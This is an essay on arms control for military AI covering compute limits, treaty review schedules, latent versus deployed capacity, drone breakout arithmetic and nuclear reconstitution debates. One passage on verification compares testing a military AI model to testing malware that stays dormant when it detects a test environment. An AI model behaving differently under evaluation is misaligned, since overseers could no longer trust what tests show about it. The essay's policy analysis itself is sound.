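If the number of chips needed for training fell 13-fold each year, satellites would stop being a reliable way to find a secret training site after about 11 months. After 32 months, the chips would fit in a shipping container. The treaty's limit of 100,000 chips would still be in force, and every party might be complying with it.

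Lowering the limit would help for a while, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Parties can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers, and giving a model more computing power when it runs.

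However, the limit might slow its own decline, because researchers need computing power to develop and test better training methods (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). This effect would help most if the treaty covered nearly all the leading laboratories, since methods published elsewhere would still reach every party.

### Why cost is an imperfect stand-in for time

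Dividing a breakout time by 13 each year would be a mistake. It would cut the 18-week drone estimate to less than ten days, although training the units alone takes four weeks. Cheaper adaptation would not shorten the estimate, because adaptation is not on the critical path. Large computing sites are also slow to build, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the biggest data centres take about two years.

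Prices also reflect business decisions. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, in which case prices would at first fall faster than the technology improves.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used more than 21,000 posted prices and found that the cost of a given quality of AI roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than 13-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models used so many more tokens. Removing tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models but substantially changed the estimated rate of price decline.

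Cost is a better guide to how many parties could attempt a breakout than to how long each would take. It can also affect time, for instance if a party can afford to run many hacking agents at once. Analysts should update the duration of each step separately and then recalculate the critical path.

### Ways to revise a limit

The simplest remedy is a scheduled review, in which inspectors update the inventory, repeat the tests and recalculate the breakout time. The interval should depend on how quickly the warning margin is shrinking. If breakout time starts at an estimated 50 weeks and falls by a third each year, and governments need 25 weeks to detect and respond, the margin disappears after about 20 months. A review every two years would then be too late, but an annual review would leave some time to negotiate and apply new limits. Parties could also require an extra review whenever a new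 open-weight model passes the end-point test.

The treaty might lower its computing limit by a fixed factor every year, which would avoid a new negotiation each time, but drafters would have to guess the right factor. If they chose threefold and the computation needed fell 13-fold a year, the limit would be about 19 times too high after two years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be about 19 times too low and could stop much harmless civilian work. A safer rule might tie the reduction to measured progress, though the parties would then have to agree on how to measure it.

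Withdrawing permitted closed models could lengthen breakout time directly, although customers would need time to switch and inspectors would struggle to confirm that the developer had deleted the weights. The parties cannot withdraw open-weight models, so they can only add each new release to everyone's inventory and tighten something else, such as access to drones or military data.

An expiry date forces governments to reconsider a treaty whose assumptions have failed, but it also gives a party a reason to wait. Levite warned that Iran could wait until the nuclear deal's main limits ended in 2031 and then legitimately move closer to a weapon. A short term reduces the risk of keeping a useless limit, but leaves less time to negotiate a replacement. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the agreement stopped being worthwhile after 18.9 months even though both countries complied, so a ten-year term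 like that of Iran's centrifuge limits would be far too long.

### Who has to agree

The four remedies differ most in what happens if governments cannot agree:

| Remedy | Who must agree when the time comes | Result if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | All parties, unless they have delegated the decision | The old limit stays and the warning margin shrinks |
| Automatic tightening | Nobody, unless the parties want to stop it | The limit tightens |
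| Withdrawal of a model | The developer's government, and usually the developer | The model stays in use and shortens breakout time |
| Expiry date | All parties, if they want to renew | The limits end |

If a review requires unanimity, the party that gains most from an outdated limit can block any change. The parties could instead let a technical body set the numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the EU's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to update computing thresholds without the full approval of the European Parliament. But EU members already accept the Commission's authority, and no comparable body could impose a military limit on both the United States and China.

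Even a body with the necessary power may not use it. The Iran deal banned certain work on weapon design, and Levite notes that monitoring the ban required only the approval of the deal's Joint Commission. The parties had still not put the monitoring into effect by 2021.

If the limit tightens automatically, disagreement does less damage to the warning margin, because an objecting party must persuade the others to stop the change. That party could also withdraw from the treaty, and probably would if the new limit threatened an important industry or a weapon it relied on. Drafters could reduce that risk by capping how far the limit can fall without a new vote.

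Inspections should ideally continue even if the limits lapse. IAEA monitoring of Iran's centrifuge production largely ended in 2021, which is one reason Sharp cannot tell how many machines Iran has today. If the parties to an AI treaty let inspections lapse too, they would face similar uncertainty when negotiating new limits.

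## Whether to cap latent capacity, deployed systems or both

Reviews can keep a treaty's numbers up to date, but the parties first have to decide what those numbers should limit. The case for limiting latent capacity runs roughly as follows:

- A cap on military AI is worth having only if it stops a party from suddenly gaining an advantage.
- A party can convert civilian AI to military use quickly.
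- Other parties cannot easily see the conversion.
- A cap on deployed systems therefore gives them little warning, so the treaty should limit latent capacity.

Even if a cap on deployed systems gives little warning, capping latent capacity is better only if the parties can check the cap and can do without what they would give up. The claims about advantage, speed and visibility also hold better in some military fields than in others.

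### Whether a cap has to prevent sudden advantage

Some caps are useful even if they give no warning, such as the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could probably build an automated launch system without the other noticing, but as long as neither has one, no software fault can start a nuclear war that way.

Lonergan describes a related danger. Deterrence depends partly on reassurance, a state's belief that it will not suffer the threatened punishment if it holds back. An AI system that retaliates too fast for anyone to stop it weakens that belief. A cap on deployed systems reduces this danger regardless of what the parties could build later.

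Warning matters most for capabilities that could win something important before other governments react. A large drone force or a campaign of network attacks might do that. A better planning tool is less likely to, because the armed forces still have to carry out the plan.

### How far civilian progress carries over

Hickey suggests treating convertibility as a rate. If civilian models improve by x per cent and military capability improves by y per cent as a result, the rate is y/x. A rate close to 1 means nearly all civilian progress carries over to military capability, which makes it hard for other states to tell a civilian programme from a military one.

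In 2024 Hickey judged the rate to be low, because models were too unreliable for most military settings and armed forces had to test them and retrain staff. That judgement is out of date for network attack. General-purpose models have since taken over AISI's hardest practice network without any military adaptation, so the rate there is probably close to 1.

Latent capacity is lower for drones. A military with a better model still has to build aircraft and train units, and Hickey adds that a drone needs a different kind of model from an office assistant. The drone's model has to handle movement through space and run on a small onboard processor, while most commercial assistants run in data centres. Planning falls in between, because civilian models write good plans but connecting them to military data can take months.

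The claim that conversion is quick is therefore true of software. It is true of drones only if the party already has the drones.

### How visible the conversion is

Hickey's analysis builds on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who describe dual-use technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell civilian uses from military ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

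Agreements are hardest to monitor when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used. If it is hard to distinguish, inspectors need to see more before they can tell whether a party is complying, and if it is also widely used, what they see will reveal more about things the treaty does not cover.

How easy it is to tell military from civilian technology can change over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets still took off from open pads. The two countries then agreed to limits on long-range missiles that did not require on-site inspections.

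Harmless satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to damage it. When the two countries discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems. Further talks also failed.

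Most components of AI are closer to the satellites. Hickey rates the distinguishability of algorithms as very low, data as low, computing power as low to medium, software built around a model as medium, and hardware as high.

Small armed drones are harder to classify than most military hardware because they may be civilian models with bombs attached. Testing a drone's software may not show whether it is military either. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the difficulty to that of testing malware that stays inactive when it detects a test environment and acts only on a real target.

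Inspections of latent capacity also carry a risk that inspections of fielded weapons mostly avoid. An inspector who tours civilian drone factories learns where a country would build its drones in a war, so a full inventory of latent capacity could serve as a list of targets. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, expected that intelligence agencies in such a world would make it their highest priority to locate the places where rivals could rebuild nuclear weapons.

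### Objections to limiting latent capacity

The most common objection to limiting latent capacity is that it would also limit civilian AI. Hickey makes this point about chips, which are used in phones, games and banks as well as weapons, so restrictions usually reduce civilian and military capacity together. The objection is convincing against limits on chips, general models and research, but much weaker against limits on stored military drones or weapon mountings, which few civilians need. Hickey considers limits on weapon platforms more practical than limits on models because they would let countries keep most of the economic benefit of AI.

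Critics can also say that the Iran deal is a poor precedent. It bound one country that had no nuclear weapons, and the governments on the other side could offer relief from severe sanctions. A treaty on military AI would have to bind two rivals with large AI industries, and neither could offer the other anything comparable.

Rivals sometimes accept limits on latent capacity, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the treaty that limited their radars. But very large radars mattered little to either country's economy, so the treaty suggests that rivals might accept limits on specialised equipment and is weak evidence about limits on AI in general.

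Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a stronger version of the objection about rivals in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China would cheat on a treaty while American law would make the United States comply. They also expect a treaty to slow the leading country while its rival catches up. Their main historical example is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish.

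Cheating would be a problem for a cap on deployed systems too, so it does not favour either kind of cap. It is a reason to limit things that outsiders can check for themselves. The German case also shows that the response to a violation can fail even when the violation is detected. The weapons inspector David Kay, cited in Ford (2010), *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, expected leaders to try harder to avoid finding a violation when the finding would force them to rearm. A cap on latent capacity would make it easier to avoid such a finding, because the evidence might be only an unusually large order of drones.

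Another objection is that capacity does not show intent. A limit on capacity applies the same number to every party, so nobody needs to prove intent, but a treaty based only on capacity would leave out useful evidence. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it, because it would do little against Russian missiles and was plainly aimed at Iran. A general AI model has no comparable features that show whom its owner is preparing to fight.

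A commercial release could push a country over a limit on latent capacity without any government decision. A treaty could therefore treat such a release as a reason for the parties to meet and adjust the limits, and count only steps that a government has to order as violations.

### Whether AI can be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that arms control is the wrong tool for AI. Negotiators can count missiles and cap their number, they say, but AI is a general-purpose technology. One model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector taking inventory could not tell these uses apart. Countries compete over computing power, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think neither inspections nor caps would work for any of these. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing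 this argument.

The argument against a cap is strong for general models, but a drone treaty could count aircraft, factories and depots. Computing power is also easier to measure than the argument implies, although a party needs few chips to adapt a model.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States and its allies deny chips, chip-making tools, software and cloud access to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They cite estimates that the advantage from controlling these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. This policy does not need a rival's consent, but it depends on tracking some of the same inputs, and Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that present controls have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking to use restricted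 chips through cloud services.

Denial would also do little to reduce rivals' existing latent capacity. It could delay their next model, but it would not affect the drones they had in storage or the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

### The dispute over states that can rearm

Even if negotiators overcame these objections and banned a capability completely, every party would still know how to rebuild it. Nuclear strategists have argued about this situation since 1946, when an American government report proposed putting dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have defended a plant against its host country, so the report proposed spreading the plants among the main powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could then seize the plants on theirs.

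Ford, a former American official responsible for nuclear nonproliferation, traces how later writers developed the idea. In 1984 Jonathan Schell proposed that countries abolish nuclear weapons but stay ready to make them again, so that "factory would deter factory". In the 1990s Michael Mazarr advocated "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which governments would partly dismantle their weapons, for instance by taking warheads off missiles, but keep the ability to rebuild a few dozen within days or weeks.

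These advocates wanted rebuilding to be quick because a virtual arsenal protects a country by letting it rebuild its weapons almost as soon as a rival does. The Iran deal instead protected other countries by lengthening Iran's breakout time.

Schelling, an economist who helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought this would make crises more dangerous, and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". If war seemed likely, every responsible government would have to assume its rivals were rearming, and would start rearming too. The first to finish might demand that its rivals surrender, or bomb their nuclear facilities.

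Mazarr replied that such a race need not be unstable, because countries would be very unlikely to adopt plans to fire each weapon as soon as they had reassembled it. Ford finds this unconvincing because the faster country would have a strong reason to strike, whatever its official doctrine, unless the slower country's facilities were safe from attack.

Bruce Blair, another advocate, argued that the first weapons to return to service would stabilize the rest of the race. Ford answers that if ready weapons are so stabilizing, it is hard to see why countries should give them up.

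Much of the disagreement is about whether a country could protect its ability to rebuild. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz suggested putting the facilities in deep tunnels. Ford points out that storage sites, assembly plants, delivery vehicles and communications would all have to survive, and an attacker might need to destroy only one of them. Schelling and Ford's argument seems stronger, because Mazarr's reply assumes that a government would hold back when it had the most to gain from attacking.

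The danger is probably smaller for narrow military AI. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009) traces much of Schelling's case to the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a major crisis. AI-guided drones do not have that power. A country without them would still have artillery, aircraft and air defences, and perhaps nuclear weapons. Software is also easier to protect than a bomb factory, because a government can keep copies of a model in many places, although drone depots and factories would be exposed.

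### A five-day head start

Schelling thought that asking whether a country "has the bomb" was too simple. He compared the question to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It does not really have one, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A schedule of how many weapons a government could mobilise, and by when, would be a better answer. A schedule for drones shows why a short head start can matter so much.

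Suppose countries A and B each have 10,000 ordinary drones in storage and finished targeting software. Each can install the software on 500 drones a day. A begins, and B notices and begins five days later. The table compares a treaty that bans AI-guided drones completely with one that lets each country field 10,000 of them.

| Day | A, under a ban | B, under a ban | A, with 10,000 allowed | B, with 10,000 allowed |
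|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 0 | 12,500 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 12,500 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 20,000 | 17,500 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A's lead peaks at 2,500 drones under both treaties. Under the ban, A has all the AI-guided drones on day 5, while under the other treaty it has 25% more than B. If 2,500 drones were enough to wreck B's depots, A could attack on day 5 and turn a lead of a few days into a lasting one. Under the ban, B would have no AI-guided drones to respond with, whereas under the other treaty it would still have 10,000 in the field.

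The size of A's force relative to B's when B begins is:

ratio = 1 + (r × h) / F

Here r is the number of drones a country can convert each day, h is the head start in days, and F is the number each country has already fielded. The ratio grows without limit as F approaches zero.

Hidden weapons have the same effect. Ford cites the strategist Herman Kahn, who argued that countries can correct a violation only if it is small compared with the forces already in place. A secret stock of 500 drones would add only 5% to a permitted force of 10,000, but under a complete ban it would give its owner a monopoly.

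One drawback of a permitted force is that either country could attack with 10,000 drones tomorrow without breaking out. Assuming a head start of only five days is also optimistic. If B took ten weeks to notice, A would have converted its whole store before B began. A would then have 10,000 drones to B's none under the ban, or 20,000 to B's 10,000 under the treaty that permits a force.

### The case for capping deployed systems

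Lonergan gives reasons why deterring the development of a future AI capability is harder than deterring a particular use of it. A government cannot easily threaten a rival over a capability that nobody can yet describe, and it may not know which signs would show that the rival was close. A government making such a threat also assumes that armed forces will successfully adopt whatever engineers develop. Lonergan considers only deterrence, but negotiators trying to limit latent capacity would face the same difficulties.

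A cap on deployed systems avoids most of the problems of capping latent capacity. The weapon exists, so the parties can describe it, and a government is clearly responsible for what its own forces have in service. Inspectors can visit military bases without examining companies' models, and civilian users lose almost nothing.

Hickey's example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It was possible because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the missiles were destabilising and were confident they could identify each other's. The United States and China have not yet agreed on which military uses of AI are dangerous to both.

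Hickey doubts that inspectors could confirm which model a weapon is running, even once it is fielded, so a cap on AI-guided drones alone would be hard to check. The parties could instead count every armed drone above a certain size, whatever software it ran, much as Cold War treaties covered whole classes of missiles.

A cap on the number of drones in service would still leave the breakout time too short, because a country could equip stored drones before other governments detected the breakout and responded.

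### Combining the two

A combined treaty would cap what each party has fielded and limit only the slow, visible steps towards having more. For drones, it might contain these rules:

- Each party may field the same small number of armed drones, and must keep them at declared bases.
- Each party must declare its stored drones and open orders, and keep the total below a limit.
- Manufacturers must seal the controls of other large drones, so that fitting weapons or new software takes longer.
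- Each party must announce large drone exercises in advance.

The treaty would not restrict chips, general models or research. Keeping armed drones at declared bases would help distinguish them from civilian drones, much as silos came to distinguish missiles from space rockets.

Slowing conversion would also allow a lower cap on fielded drones. If the parties wanted a head start to give no more than a 25% advantage, each would need to field at least:

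F = (r × h) / 0.25

At 500 conversions a day and a head start of five days, F is 10,000. If seals cut the rate to 100 a day, F falls to 2,000. At that lower rate, if inspectors visited the depots once a week, a violator could have up to seven days before they noticed, and F would be 2,800. With ten weeks before discovery, F would be 28,000, and the treaty would hardly limit anything. Frequent visits to depots therefore matter as much as the seals.

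Schelling mentions a similar arrangement as one calmer way a crisis might end. Disarmed countries might agree to rebuild small deterrent forces together, under the inspectors already in place. The combined treaty would set up those forces in advance, when the parties had time to negotiate.

A treaty that caps both latent capacity and deployed systems has two main weaknesses. It would not cover cheap drones below the size limit, which a party could buy in large numbers. Countries at war would also be unlikely to join. Ukraine, for example, has no reason to accept a small fixed number of systems while it is fighting Russia.

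### Which design suits which field

| Domain | Cap on deployed systems only | Cap on latent capacity only | Combined cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | Implausible, because inspectors cannot count copies of software | Implausible, except as a short delay | Implausible, because no slow, visible step remains |
| Planning assistance | Plausible for a few named uses | Implausible, because it would restrict ordinary office AI | Adds little |
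| Target recognition for drones | Plausible, but gives too little warning | Plausible for stocks and production, but leaves fielded forces uncapped | Most plausible, for larger armed drones |

For drones, the combined treaty is the best of the three because the slow steps involve physical equipment. It would still depend on the sealed controls, because without them the civilian route would leave no warning margin.

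The slow steps in developing AI for military planning are preparing data and approving software. Outsiders can see neither, so a narrow rule about use is more realistic than a cap. Governments could extend the understanding that humans control nuclear launch decisions to other decisions, such as orders to attack a rival's early-warning satellites. Observers at staff exercises could check that a person makes these decisions. Such a rule would give little warning of a breakout, but for these decisions the main benefit is avoiding accidents.

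For network attack, neither kind of cap seems workable for long. A party that already has a strong model may need only two to eight weeks to break out, and the same skills help defenders find and repair faults. Governments could instead agree to ban attacks on certain targets, such as hospitals or nuclear command systems. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in certain contexts. But other governments would learn of a violation of the ban only after the damage.

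Developers can also give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and gave selected defenders access to the model first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the danger. A treaty that restricted access to the strongest models would have the same weakness.
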